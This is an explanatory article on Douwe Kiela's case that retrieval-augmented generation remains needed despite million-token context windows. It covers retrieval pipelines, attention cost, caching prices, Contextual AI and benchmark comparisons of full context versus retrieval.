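# Douwe Kiela on Retrieval versus Long Context Windows

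## Retrieval, context windows and Kiela's part in the dispute

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from material outside its training data. A system finds relevant passages in that material and gives them to the model along with the question. Since 2023, developers have raised the amount of text a model can process at once from a few thousand words to roughly 750,000, and each increase has brought new claims that RAG is dead. Douwe Kiela, a co-author of the 2020 paper that introduced RAG, believes models will need retrieval no matter how much text they can process.

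### Two ways to supply missing information

A model's built-in knowledge ends with its training data. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its leading models, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, so somebody has to add information about later events to the model's input. The same is true of a company's private archive, whatever its date.

Developers measure input in tokens, the units of text that a model processes and that customers pay for. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens equal about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. The question and the supplied documents have to fit inside it, usually with room for the answer.

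The older way to fill the context window is a fixed retrieval pipeline, the narrow form of RAG, in which every question triggers one search before the model answers. In *RAG Inventor Talks Agents, Grounded AI, and Enterprise Impact*, an interview with the venture capital firm Madrona, Kiela gave a typical question for such a system, which asked how much Meta spent on research and development in the fourth quarter of 2024 and how that compared with the year before. The answer might be somewhere in a few million pages of company filings.

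Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software cuts the filings into pieces, often about a paragraph long. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built the original system on Wikipedia, which they split into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. A neural network then converts each piece into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The system stores these lists in an index.

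A companion network converts the question about Meta into a list of numbers of the same length. To compare the question with a piece, the system multiplies their lists number by number and adds up the products. A high total means a close match. The system keeps the *k* pieces with the highest totals (Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 in training), and approximate search methods let it find them without scoring the whole index.

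Closeness in meaning is a rough guide to relevance, though. Madrona's interviewer, Jon Turow, gave the example of "non-dairy", whose embedding will be much like that of "milk". A passage on Meta's research spending in the wrong year could easily score as high as one about the right year. Many pipelines therefore add a reranker, a more accurate model that scores the question and one candidate piece together. It is too slow for millions of pieces but fast enough for a shortlist. The 2020 system had no reranker, but Kiela told Madrona that a production system needs a state-of-the-art one. The best few pieces then go into the context window with the question, and the language model writes its answer. Ten pieces of 100 words come to only about 1,300 tokens.

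These steps can fail without anyone noticing. If a cut falls in the middle of the table that holds the spending figure, or the right piece ranks eleventh when the system keeps ten, the model has to answer without that figure.

In the Madrona interview, Kiela called this fixed pipeline "passive retrieval" and "old-school RAG", and said that it doesn't really work. He prefers what he calls active retrieval, which most people now call agentic search. The model decides whether and where to search, reads the results, and searches again if the first attempt didn't find what it needed. Kiela counts this as RAG, but some people who say RAG is dead mean only the fixed pipeline, so part of the dispute is over what "RAG" means.

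The full-context approach skips the search step and puts the whole document collection into the context window, leaving the model to identify the relevant parts. This avoids losing information when text is split or ranked, but the model has to process every page.

### What it takes to read *n* tokens

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer does two kinds of work. One kind treats every token separately and puts it through the same series of multiplications, so twice as many tokens take twice the work. The other kind is attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The model compares the second token with the first, the third with the first two, and so on down the text. Counting each token's comparison with itself, *n* tokens require *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons, or about half of *n* squared. The total is roughly

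$$\text{work}(n) \approx a\,n + b\,n^2$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the size and design of the model. In a large model *a* is far bigger than *b*, so for short inputs the squared part hardly shows. It catches up as the text gets longer. Going from 100,000 tokens to 1 million multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100: each round of attention goes from about 5 billion comparisons to about 500 billion. The 1,300 tokens from the retrieval pipeline need fewer than a million.

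Engineers have found ways to reduce this computation. *Primers • Gemma 4*, a technical guide to a family of Google models, describes a design that alternates full attention with local attention, in which a token attends only to neighbours within a window of *w* tokens. The work in a local layer then grows with *n* times *w*. With *w* at 1,000, a local layer needs about a billion comparisons for a million tokens, instead of 500 billion. But the design keeps some full-attention layers, including the last one, so the total work still has a squared term, though a smaller one.

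Long context windows place heavy demands on hardware. When Google first offered a million-token window, Gartenberg (2024) described it as "computationally intensive" in *What is a long context window?*, a post on the company's blog. Nikolay Savinov, one of the research leads, said in the same post that 10 million tokens came close to the thermal limit of Google's chips. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports Meta's statement that its 2025 model Llama 4 Scout requires eight Nvidia H100 processors for 1.4 million tokens of context.

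A company that asks a thousand questions about the same documents need not pay for a thousand full readings. With prompt caching, the provider stores the model's processed form of a repeated input and reuses it for later questions. Those questions skip the computationally heavy first pass over the text, including the part that grows with *n* squared. Every new token in the question or answer still has to attend to all the stored ones, so the work per new token keeps growing with *n*. Caching also suits text that rarely changes, because the processed form of each token depends on everything before it. A correction on page one invalidates the stored version of all the pages after it.

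Providers pass on much of the saving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices per million input tokens of $10 uncached, $12.50 to write to the cache and $1 to read from it. All three rates double when a request exceeds 272,000 tokens. A collection of 900,000 tokens would therefore cost $18 per question without caching. With caching, the first question would cost $22.50 and each later one $1.80, excluding the charges for the question itself and the answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a larger discount, with input tokens at $8 per million and cache reads at 20 cents, one fortieth of the full price.

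### From 100,000 tokens to 10 million and back to 1 million

Early context windows were so small that developers had little choice but to use retrieval. Google's programming guide *Long context* links RAG's rapid adoption to that limit.

The first big jump came on 11 May 2023, when Anthropic raised Claude's window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or about 75,000 words (*Introducing 100K Context Windows*, 2023). In February 2024, Pichai and Hassabis announced Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Our next-generation model*. Its standard window was 128,000 tokens, up from its predecessor's 32,000, and a limited group of developers and business customers could use up to 1 million. Pichai and Hassabis also reported successful research tests at 10 million tokens and a 99% score on a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must find one fact hidden in a long text, here up to 1 million tokens.

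On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout with an advertised window of 10 million tokens, up from 128,000 in the previous generation. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company trained the model on lengths of 256,000 tokens, about a fortieth of the advertised window, and relied on design features to carry its abilities over to longer inputs. How well they carry over determines the model's effective context length, the input length up to which it keeps its accuracy. A model's effective context length is often shorter than its advertised window.

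Scout's release prompted another round of claims that RAG was dead. Kiela responded somewhat wearily in *RAG is dead, long live RAG!*, writing that every few months a model appears with a larger context window and social media fills with posts announcing that nobody needs retrieval any more.

The leading models have much smaller windows than Scout's 10 million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, the immediate predecessor of Fable 5.2, and for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives that model's window as up to 1 million tokens. Google released the newer Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. A report by 杨 (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews, *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, gives its window as the same size,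 shared by input, reasoning and output.

The standard context window at the end of 2026 is about as large as the one Google previewed almost three years earlier, but it is more widely available. In early 2024, a million-token window was an experiment for selected customers. Now even Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's model for high-volume work, offers one, at prices that start at 10 cents per million input tokens.

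### The 2020 paper and the company that followed

Kiela and his colleagues developed RAG while he was at Facebook AI Research. He told Madrona that he had been working on "grounding", which at the time mostly meant tying the meaning of words to something outside language, such as pictures of cats. He and his doctoral student Ethan Perez wondered whether they could ground language in other text instead, and Wikipedia was the obvious candidate. They teamed up with Patrick Lewis and Sebastian Riedel in London, who were building systems to answer open-ended factual questions. Lewis became the paper's first author and Kiela its last. Kiela adds that others were working on similar ideas, and he singles out REALM, a Google project from about the same time.

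The paper's central idea is to join two kinds of memory. A trained model holds some facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can easily look these facts up there or correct them. An outside index holds facts as readable text. Lewis and colleagues combined the two in a single probability. For a question *x* and a possible answer *y*, one version of their system computes

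$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

where *z* runs over the *k* passages that the search returns. Each passage gets a weight for how well it matches the question, the model works out how likely the answer is given that passage, and the system adds up the weighted results. A second version lets the balance between passages shift from one token of the answer to the next, which helps when an answer draws on several sources.

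Training adjusted the question encoder and the answer generator together, while the document index stayed fixed. The training data contained only questions and correct answers, with no labels showing which passage was the right one. However, the search component had already been trained on labelled passages in earlier work.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the better version of the RAG system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters and no outside source, scored 34.5%. The part of the RAG system that wrote the answers had only 400 million parameters, so access to Wikipedia made up for a large difference in size. When none of the passages it found contained the answer, the system was still right 11.8% of the time, using information stored in its own parameters.

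Two further benefits have been central to the argument ever since. One is attribution, which means linking a claim in an answer to the passage that supports it. This is possible because people can read the passages in the index. The other is freshness, or how well answers reflect data that changed after the model was trained. Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the index updates the system's knowledge without retraining the model.

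Kiela later became head of research at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and in 2023 he founded Contextual AI with Amanpreet Singh, as AI Engineer's *Douwe Kiela* recounts. The company sold businesses a platform for answering questions from their own documents, and its customers included the chip maker Qualcomm. It built its own rerankers and a language model trained to answer only from the material it was given.

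Kiela had a financial interest in the dispute. When he replied to claims that retrieval was dead, he was chief executive of a company that sold it, and his post ends by inviting readers with data problems to get in touch. Companies that sell long-context models have a financial interest too, since they charge by the token and earn more revenue when customers fill the context window.

On 19 May 2026, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that Google DeepMind had agreed to hire Kiela and more than 20 researchers from Contextual AI and to license the company's technology. Babu and Cai's Reuters report, *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says*, puts the price at $80 million to $90 million, citing one unnamed person. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) puts it at roughly $100 million, citing unnamed people. Google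 declined to comment to Reuters. AI Engineer now lists Kiela as a Google DeepMind researcher and former chief executive of Contextual AI.

He thus works for the developer that first offered a million-token window, but this isn't evidence that he has changed his mind about retrieval. Even while he was selling retrieval, he told Madrona that people should use RAG and also have "a long-context window as long as you can get".

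## Kiela's case for keeping retrieval

Kiela made his fullest case in "RAG is dead, long live RAG!", published in April 2025, the month Meta released Llama 4 Scout. He names three problems that RAG was meant to solve, then gives four reasons why a company can't just load all its data into the context window. His interviews explain his reasoning further and include most of his concessions.

### The problems RAG was meant to solve

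Small context windows helped RAG spread, but Kiela wrote on LinkedIn that his team hadn't been creating "a workaround for small context windows". He said they had wanted a principled way to give models outside knowledge. He wasn't entirely consistent about this, since in the Madrona interview he described RAG as a solution for people who have "more information than you can put in the context", a problem that a large enough window would solve.

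The three problems Kiela points to are private data, outdated knowledge, and invented answers that nobody can trace to a source. He told Madrona that keeping knowledge current was part of the original motivation, and that he and his colleagues later tried to build a small language model that could reason and write English but knew no facts. It would rely on the search component for all of them. He said this was quite difficult to get working.

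Invented answers are usually called hallucinations, a word Kiela dislikes because people apply it to any mistake. He defines hallucination as output that isn't grounded in the material a model has been given as true. RAG supplies such material, and a reader can check the answer against it. In the post he writes that RAG "solves this", but he was more careful with Madrona, where he called 100% accuracy a pipe dream. Even when RAG finds the right passage, the model may not use it. In Fresh Consulting's podcast interview *The Future Of Enterprise AI*, Kiela said that general-purpose models sometimes "think they know better than the context they're given", which is why his company trained its own model to stick to the supplied text.

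These are all good reasons to give a model outside information, but they don't show that it needs a search step. A company that pastes its current price list into the context window also gives the model private, up-to-date information, and the model can cite the line it used. The case against the full-context approach therefore has to rest on Kiela's other reasons, which he labels scalability, accuracy, latency and efficiency.

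### Four reasons not to load everything

Kiela's first argument in the post is scalability. He writes that company data runs to terabytes or petabytes, so even a window of 10 million tokens holds only a tiny fraction of it. At roughly four characters per token, a terabyte of plain English text is about 250 billion tokens, or 25,000 times Scout's advertised window. The real gap is somewhat smaller because much of a company's storage holds images, video and duplicate files. But if only 1% of the terabyte is useful text, that is still 2.5 billion tokens, or 2,500 times the window of today's leading models. Counting documents gives a similar figure. Kiela told Madrona that customers have a million documents or even tens of millions, and a million documents of 2,000 tokens each would contain 2 billion tokens.

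People often don't know what documents their company has, so they can miss useful files when they choose by hand what to load into a prompt. In his conference talk *Specialized RAG Agents*, Kiela (2025) described an engineer at Qualcomm who used the system to discover a seven-year-old document that answered questions he had long had.

Kiela argues that a model's effective context length is much shorter than its advertised window. He writes that performance degrades long before the official limit and that models have trouble with information deep inside a long input, a pattern he calls the "context cliff". If he is right, adding documents can make an answer less accurate even when they all fit in the window.

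Kiela's description of real company files suggests one way this could happen. He told Fresh Consulting that a large company keeps several versions of the same document, including drafts and finals, with conflicting information. A model that receives all of them has to work out which one to rely on. A retrieval system can settle some of that beforehand, using information about each file. On O'Reilly Media's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* in 2025, Kiela explained that developers can instruct a reranker to prefer recent documents, or ones the chief executive wrote. A developer could also put dates and authors into a long prompt and give the model the same instruction. The advantage of retrieval here therefore depends on how well models follow such instructions across a million tokens, which developers can improve.

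Kiela writes that loading everything into the context window increases latency so much that people give up before they get a response. Retrieval also takes time, particularly with several stages, but he told O'Reilly Media that the delay is "not that bad" because each stage leaves fewer candidates for the next.

He also said that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make the full-context approach worse in both cost and latency. This follows from the arithmetic of attention. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning with a million tokens of documents in the window, one round of attention takes about 10 billion comparisons for the reasoning alone. With 1,300 retrieved tokens instead, it takes about 63 million, or roughly 160 times fewer. Caching the documents doesn't remove this difference. But it also came up in the same conversation that people seem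 much more relaxed about latency when they use reasoning models.

Kiela's most memorable examples are about efficiency. He writes that nobody reads an entire textbook every time they need to answer a simple question, and that RAG is the equivalent of going straight to the relevant page. With Madrona he used Harry Potter as an example, saying that a model without retrieval has to read the whole book for every question about it. With O'Reilly Media he asked whether anyone needs to read all the books to find out who the headmaster is. The seven novels contain about 1.1 million words, or nearly 1.5 million tokens, so they wouldn't quite fit into a current context window.

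The examples work because the answer is in one place. A reader who wants to know how Harry's view of Snape changes over the series needs most of the books, or at least many passages from them, and a search for the closest ten paragraphs would work badly. Prompt caching has also weakened the comparison with human reading. A person who has read a textbook doesn't start again from page one for the next question, and with caching a model doesn't either, although each use of the stored text still costs something.

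### Contextual AI's test of its own system

In 2024, a year before the post, Kiela's company, Contextual AI, had tried to measure the difference. Its *Introducing RAG 2.0* announced a system whose search component and language model were trained together, and compared it with long context windows using a version of the needle-in-a-haystack test.

The company built a haystack of 2 million tokens from biographies, without repeating any text. This is a harder test than hiding an odd sentence in unrelated filler, because a system has to distinguish one person's details from similar details about many others. The company then asked three systems more than 100 biographical questions, using haystacks of 2,000 to 2 million tokens. They were its own jointly trained system; "frozen RAG", which connects off-the-shelf components without training them for each other; and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which read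 the haystack directly.

Contextual AI reported that its system was more accurate than the alternatives and used much less computation than long-context models. But it ran GPT-4 Turbo only on haystacks of up to 32,000 tokens, a quarter of that model's 128,000-token window and 1.6% of the largest haystack. Beyond 32,000 tokens, it compared its system only with two retrieval systems. The test could show whether retrieval holds up as a collection grows and whether joint training helps, but not how a model with a million-token window would have done on a million tokens, because the test included no such model. Google had previewed one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in February of that year.

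The questions also favour retrieval because each asks for a particular fact from a biography, much like the headmaster question. The sample of 100 questions is small. A system that gets 80 of them right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 72% and 88%, so modest gaps between systems are weak evidence of a real difference. The saving in computation is easier to believe, since a system that passes a few paragraphs to the model processes less text than one that passes 2 million tokens.

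These results are very weak evidence about the full-context approach in December 2026. They come from a company's test of its own product, published in an announcement that invited readers to join a waiting list. They are also more than two years old, and GPT-4 Turbo is several generations behind current models.

### Where he gives ground

Kiela calls the choice between retrieval and long context windows a false dichotomy. He says the same of choosing between RAG and fine-tuning (training a model further on specialized examples), and between RAG and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. He describes a different role for each method. Fine-tuning improves how a model handles information, MCP makes it easier to connect an agent to a retrieval system, and a longer window leaves room for more search results.

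The ranking can be less precise with that extra room. If a system keeps 500 passages of 130 tokens each instead of ten, it uses 65,000 tokens, which fits easily into a current window. Kiela told O'Reilly Media that finding as much relevant information as possible and putting it all into a long-context model will probably work best. When asked what he wanted from model developers over the following 6 to 12 months, he said it would be nice if longer context "actually worked", and added that people would still need RAG.

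He also accepts that some tasks don't suit retrieval. He told Madrona that summarizing a document isn't a RAG problem, and that the best approach is to put the whole document into the context window. The question new users tend to ask first, "What's in the data?", isn't a RAG problem either, because no passage contains the answer, though a search over the documents' titles and descriptions might help. He grants that with a single document, a system can probably answer lots of questions pretty well, but he objects when the collection is large.

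His most damaging admissions are about retrieval itself. He told O'Reilly Media that long context systems are easy to build, while RAG systems are annoying. He said of the many libraries for extracting text from PDFs, "They're all terrible", and if extraction goes wrong, clever indexing can't fix it. He told Madrona that companies build a demo themselves and then find that "everything breaks down after a hundred documents", when they have a million. According to TBPN Digest's *Contextual AI CEO Douwe Kiela on RAG 2.0* (2025), a summary of a July 2025 interview, he considers enterprise search still unsolved at scale.

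This complicates the argument from accuracy. Long inputs make models less reliable, but to know whether that favors retrieval, someone would have to compare the loss with what a real retrieval system misses. By Kiela's own account, many real systems miss a lot. He was selling a remedy for that problem, so he had reason to stress how badly home-made systems perform. Still, a company with a few hundred documents could reasonably conclude from his interviews that it should try the long context window first.

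### Which of the reasons could expire

The post has a section headed "Why We Still Need RAG (And Always Will)", but the sentence beneath is milder: "Efficient and precise retrieval will always play a role in AI." Hardly anyone would dispute that retrieval will have some role. The heading's claim that people will always need RAG is much stronger, and only some of Kiela's reasons could support it.

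Accuracy, latency and cost can all improve as developers train models to handle long inputs better, chips get faster, and providers cut prices. Kiela seemed to allow for this when he told Madrona that growing the context "doesn't really work yet". The argument from accuracy doesn't rule out a future model that reads a million tokens as reliably as a thousand. The arguments from latency and cost are a bit more durable, because processing more text will always take more work than processing less. But the difference stops mattering once it falls to a fraction of a second and a fraction of a cent.

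The size of a collection is different, since improving the model doesn't make a company's archive smaller. If a model's window could hold the 2.5 billion tokens from earlier, each question would cost $500 at 20 cents per million tokens, the rate Anthropic charges for reading cached input to Claude Fable 5.2. The price would have to fall by a factor of 50,000 to reach one cent per question. Windows would also have to grow 2,500-fold, and the standard window has barely grown in almost three years. This doesn't prove that retrieval will "always" be needed, since nobody knows what windows or prices will look like in 2050, but long context is unlikely to replace it for archives this large any time soon, and archives will keep growing in the meantime.

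The privacy of data and how often it changes also support retrieval, but less broadly. A company's private files will stay out of public training data, and tomorrow's documents can't be in a model trained today, so the model will always need another source for them. It may not need to search that source. If the files are few and everyone may read them, the company can load the latest versions into the context window. When employees have different permissions, the system has to select files for each user, because a shared context would expose every file to everyone who asks. Frequent changes make a large stored context expensive to maintain. For small, stable collections that all users may see, neither problem arises, and the case for retrieval depends on accuracy, speed and price.

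Kiela quotes a comparison from Twitter that sums up the argument from size: saying that large context windows replace RAG is like saying nobody needs hard drives because computers have enough RAM, the fast memory that holds what a computer is working on. Memory has become much cheaper over the decades, but computers still have hard drives. Kiela doesn't mention that when a database is small enough to fit in RAM, engineers often do keep all of it there because that is faster and simpler.

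### From RAG 2.0 to context engineering

In 2024 Kiela's company was mainly arguing against other forms of RAG. *Introducing RAG 2.0* compares the usual assembly of off-the-shelf parts to Frankenstein's monster and recommends training the parts together as one system. The idea went back to the original RAG paper. Kiela told Madrona that the paper included a "frozen" version, without training, that performed worse.

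By 2025 Kiela was talking more about the system around the model. In his conference talk he estimated that the language model may be only 20% of that system, and argued that a merely adequate model with excellent retrieval can beat a better model with poor retrieval. In July, according to TBPN Digest, he said that the leading models had become so similar that giving them the right context set one product apart from another. He had adopted the newer term "context engineering" for this work. When he spoke to Fresh Consulting, about two and a half years after founding his company, he described RAG as one version of the broader problem of giving machines context. Context engineering also covers an agent's memory, its use of tools, and its record of past actions. Customers could by then connect whichever language model they liked, which is slightly at odds with the earlier insistence on training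 everything together.

The broader framing makes his position easier to defend. If retrieval includes every method of choosing what a model sees, it will survive almost any technical change, even one that ends the pipelines most people call RAG. "Always will" is then close to true by definition, so a company can no longer use it to decide whether to build an index.

In March 2026 Kiela appeared on an S&P Global podcast about agents. Hanselman (2026), in *Next in Tech*, summarizes a conversation about data quality and preparing the right information for agents, and mentions neither RAG nor context windows. One theme was that good agents should reverse the old computing rule of "garbage in, garbage out" by turning garbage into information. For example, an agent could assess the quality of messy files and apply the right security controls to them. Kiela had given companies similar advice in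 his 2025 talk, telling them not to wait until all their data was clean.

Kiela promised to update his post, which is also at isragdeadyet.com, whenever a new wave of "RAG is dead" claims appeared. A copy archived in June 2026 has the same text as his 2025 version and still presents Llama 4 Scout as Meta's latest breakthrough. He doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the dispute since Bloomberg reported his move to Google DeepMind in May 2026.

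## The case for putting everything in the context window

When Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, Yao Fu, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote on Twitter that "The 10M context kills RAG." Zilliz, which sells a vector database, the software that stores embeddings for a retrieval pipeline, quotes the remark and disagrees with it in *Will Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Be Killed by Long-Context LLMs?* Others agreed with Fu, including the blogger gonzoml, who expected in *Big Post About Big Context* that RAG would die out or survive only in special cases. Their argument is stronger than Kiela's comparison with rereading a textbook suggests.

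### Searching and reasoning together

A fixed retrieval pipeline searches once, before the model starts working on the question. Suppose a factory worker asks what happens if a robot takes 1,000 milliseconds to stop when its safety limit is 200. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this example because the answer depends on the definition of the limit, how the robot stops, and how the control system interprets both. A search for the passages closest to the question could easily return one of these and miss the others, and the model can't go back for them. With the whole manual in the context window, the model can draw on any page at every step of its answer. Vellum's *RAG vs Long Context?* (2024) lists this as the first advantage of long context.

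Kiela's argument from size applies to large archives, which many people don't have. In *Towards Long Context RAG*, Liu (2024) accepted that most small collections fit in 1 million to 10 million tokens. A million tokens is about seven novels (Willison, 2024) or seven of Uber's annual reports (Liu, 2024). Elastic puts it at about 2,000 small pages, which is often more than all the data people have stored. These estimates of how much data people have are impressions, not counts. But neither source had a reason to exaggerate, since Liu was writing for LlamaIndex, which makes tools for RAG, and Elastic sells search software.

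Fu also had an answer to the complaint about rereading. Liu credits him with suggesting what providers now sell as prompt caching.

The full-context approach also leaves less to maintain. In *RAG vs Long Context in 2026*, the developer alexcloudstar (2026) described replacing a six-month-old retrieval pipeline that helped draft replies to support tickets. The old system needed re-indexing whenever documents changed and more tuning whenever a new type of document arrived, and it sometimes ranked a clearly relevant document fourth. The replacement, which took a Sunday afternoon, was one cached prompt containing all 180,000 tokens of support documents. Another developer, akitaonrails (2026), recalls in *Is RAG Dead?* that using the pipelines of 2023 meant fetching the top five pieces and having to "pray the right ones came back".

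### Which approach gives better answers

In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested the idea in *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?*, which introduced LOFT, a benchmark of realistic tasks with up to a million tokens of context. Long-context models rivalled the best retrieval and RAG systems without being trained for these tasks. They had more trouble with questions that resemble database queries, which require combining several operations, such as filtering records and then counting them.

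Qiu, Embar and colleagues argue in *Eliciting In-context Retrieval and Reasoning for Long-context Large Language Models* that LOFT's contexts are too simple and make the models look better than they are. Their benchmark adds passages that a good search system might mistake for the right one, which makes it more like the company files Kiela describes, with their conflicting drafts and final versions.

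Google's own test of Gemini 1.5 Pro had a different weakness. According to Zilliz, the model answered questions about *Les Misérables* with all 710,000 tokens of the novel in its context window. It beat Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 2.1, which received at most 4,000 tokens of retrieved passages. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was also a newer model, so the test doesn't show how much of its advantage, if any, came from the longer input.

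A fair test gives the same model both the full text and retrieved pieces of it. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) did this on nine English datasets. Full context was more accurate on average and retrieval was much cheaper, according to the summary in *RAG vs. Long-Context LLMs*. The researchers also proposed Self-Route, which lets the model judge whether a question needs the full text. Later in 2024, *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* reported the opposite result. Its method kept the retrieved pieces in their original order, and with the right number of pieces it beat full context while using far fewer tokens. Hamilton and colleagues also cite this finding.

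Work from 2025 helps explain the disagreement. *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (January 2025) found that full context generally did better on question answering, except on questions about dialogues, where retrieval did better. *LaRA* (2025) ran eleven models on 2,326 test cases and found that the better choice depended on the model, the length of the text and the task. According to the summary of those results in *Route Before Retrieve* (2026), stronger models did better with the full text and weaker ones with retrieval. Full text also did better on reasoning and comparison, while retrieval was safer when the model should have declined to answer.

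In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticize LaRA for generating its questions from isolated pieces of text. This leads to simple, local questions, which probably helps retrieval. Their own test uses 103 novels in English and Chinese, averaging more than 250,000 tokens each. They had a model write questions about the wider story, using passages from each book and plot summaries from Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart. They then discarded any question that one of four leading models could answer from memory. That and other filters cut 11,584 questions to 1,124.

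Four of the models in the table had windows of a million tokens, large enough to hold any one of the books. Each score is the share of questions a model answered correctly.

| Model | Fixed retrieval pipeline | Full context |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 49.6% |

The strongest model gained almost 30 percentage points from reading the whole book, while the weakest gained almost nothing. Even the best agentic search result, with Claude Opus 4, was only 64.8%.

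The retrieval pipeline was weak, though. It gave the model three 512-token pieces with no reranker, which is what Kiela calls "old-school RAG". On two thirds of the questions, either every model succeeded with this pipeline or every model failed, so most outcomes seem to have depended on the search. The result shows that reading a whole novel works better than a poor search, but a better search might have closed much of the gap.

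Hamilton and colleagues gave retrieval a better chance by choosing the two methods that had worked best in an earlier study. These supplied about 8,400 tokens per question. The full-context version received the manuals for a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm, about 248,000 tokens in all. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, each answered 162 questions that experts had checked. The models were right 73.1% of the time with full context and 65.4% of the time with the better retrieval method.

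The two methods often failed on different questions. Of the 324 questions, 52 were answered correctly only by full context and 27 only by retrieval. A system that always picked the right method would have scored 81.5%, beating full context by more than full context beat retrieval. No such system exists, but there seems to be a lot to gain from combining the two. The AI judge also sometimes marked an answer wrong for correctly stating that the manuals didn't contain the information.

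In October 2026, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* similarly described the research as showing that full context is generally more accurate but costs substantially more. Kiela's argument from accuracy therefore looks weak for a collection that fits in the window, at least if the model is strong and the alternative is a simple retrieval pipeline.

### How accuracy changes with length

These comparisons don't show whether Kiela's "context cliff" exists. That would take a separate test that changes only the length of the input.

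Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure how input length affects reliability. Chroma ran needle-in-a-haystack tests on 18 models, keeping the question and the hidden sentence the same while adding irrelevant text. All the models became less reliable as the input grew. Chroma sells retrieval software, so this finding suits its business, but the design is sensible and the company published its code.

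The models' accuracy fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence used different wording. It also fell when the text contained near misses. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the text also included advice from a college professor. The models did better when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences into random order, and Chroma couldn't explain why.

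Chroma also placed the sentence at 11 different positions and found no notable difference on this task, which counts against Kiela's point about information deep inside a long input.

Modarressi and colleagues' 2025 benchmark NoLiMa makes the needle test harder by removing the words that the question and the needle share. In an example that Chroma quotes, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. Accuracy on such questions drops significantly as the text gets longer. But 72.4% of them require such outside knowledge, so NoLiMa tests more than the ability to handle long text.

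Chroma also ran a test closer to ordinary use, with 306 questions about long chat histories. The models answered each question twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. The gap shows the benefit of perfect retrieval, which is more than any company can expect to gain. The researchers made the short versions from labelled answers and corrected them by hand, while a real search system would sometimes miss the relevant part or return the wrong one.

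Retrieval also becomes less accurate as the text gets longer, because a bigger collection contains more passages that resemble the right one. Du and colleagues compared accuracy on books of up to 128,000 tokens with accuracy on all books up to a million. Accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points with full context and by 6.8 with the fixed pipeline. Both groups include the shorter books, so the drop for books over 128,000 tokens must be larger. Among the million-token models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro had stable accuracy at every length.

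This was a big improvement on the previous year. In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, Leng et al. (2024) tested 20 models and found that only a handful stayed consistent above 64,000 tokens.

The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly found a gradual decline rather than a "cliff". The decline varied a lot with the model and the question, and one model showed none when reading novels. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon, so they don't establish the effective context length of the leading models in December 2026. These models probably handle long novels at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025. A near-perfect score on a simple needle test wouldn't show that they can handle harder tasks, because models already had such scores in 2024, when most still struggled with those tasks.

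### What a question costs

A million-token collection is 100 times as much input as 10,000 retrieved tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the collection costs only 10 times as much, but actual prices vary too much for this to be a useful rule of thumb.

The table adds Anthropic's model and retrieval to the earlier example of a 900,000-token collection. It is based on the assumption that Claude Fable 5.2 has the same million-token window as its predecessor, and excludes the charge for the answer.

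| Input for one question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole collection, uncached | $18.00 | $7.20 |
| Whole collection, read from the cache | $1.80 | $0.18 |
| 10,000 retrieved tokens, uncached | $0.10 | $0.08 |

With caching, full context costs 18 times as much as retrieval on OpenAI's model but only 2.25 times as much on Anthropic's, because Anthropic gives a larger cache discount and OpenAI charges higher rates for long requests.

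The user pays to fill the cache with the first question, and according to the website Knaisoma, later questions get the discount only if they arrive before the cache expires. An employee who asks one question each morning might pay the full price every time. The extra costs of retrieval are small by comparison. Hamilton and colleagues paid 2 cents per million tokens to create embeddings and 10 cents per gigabyte per day to store them.

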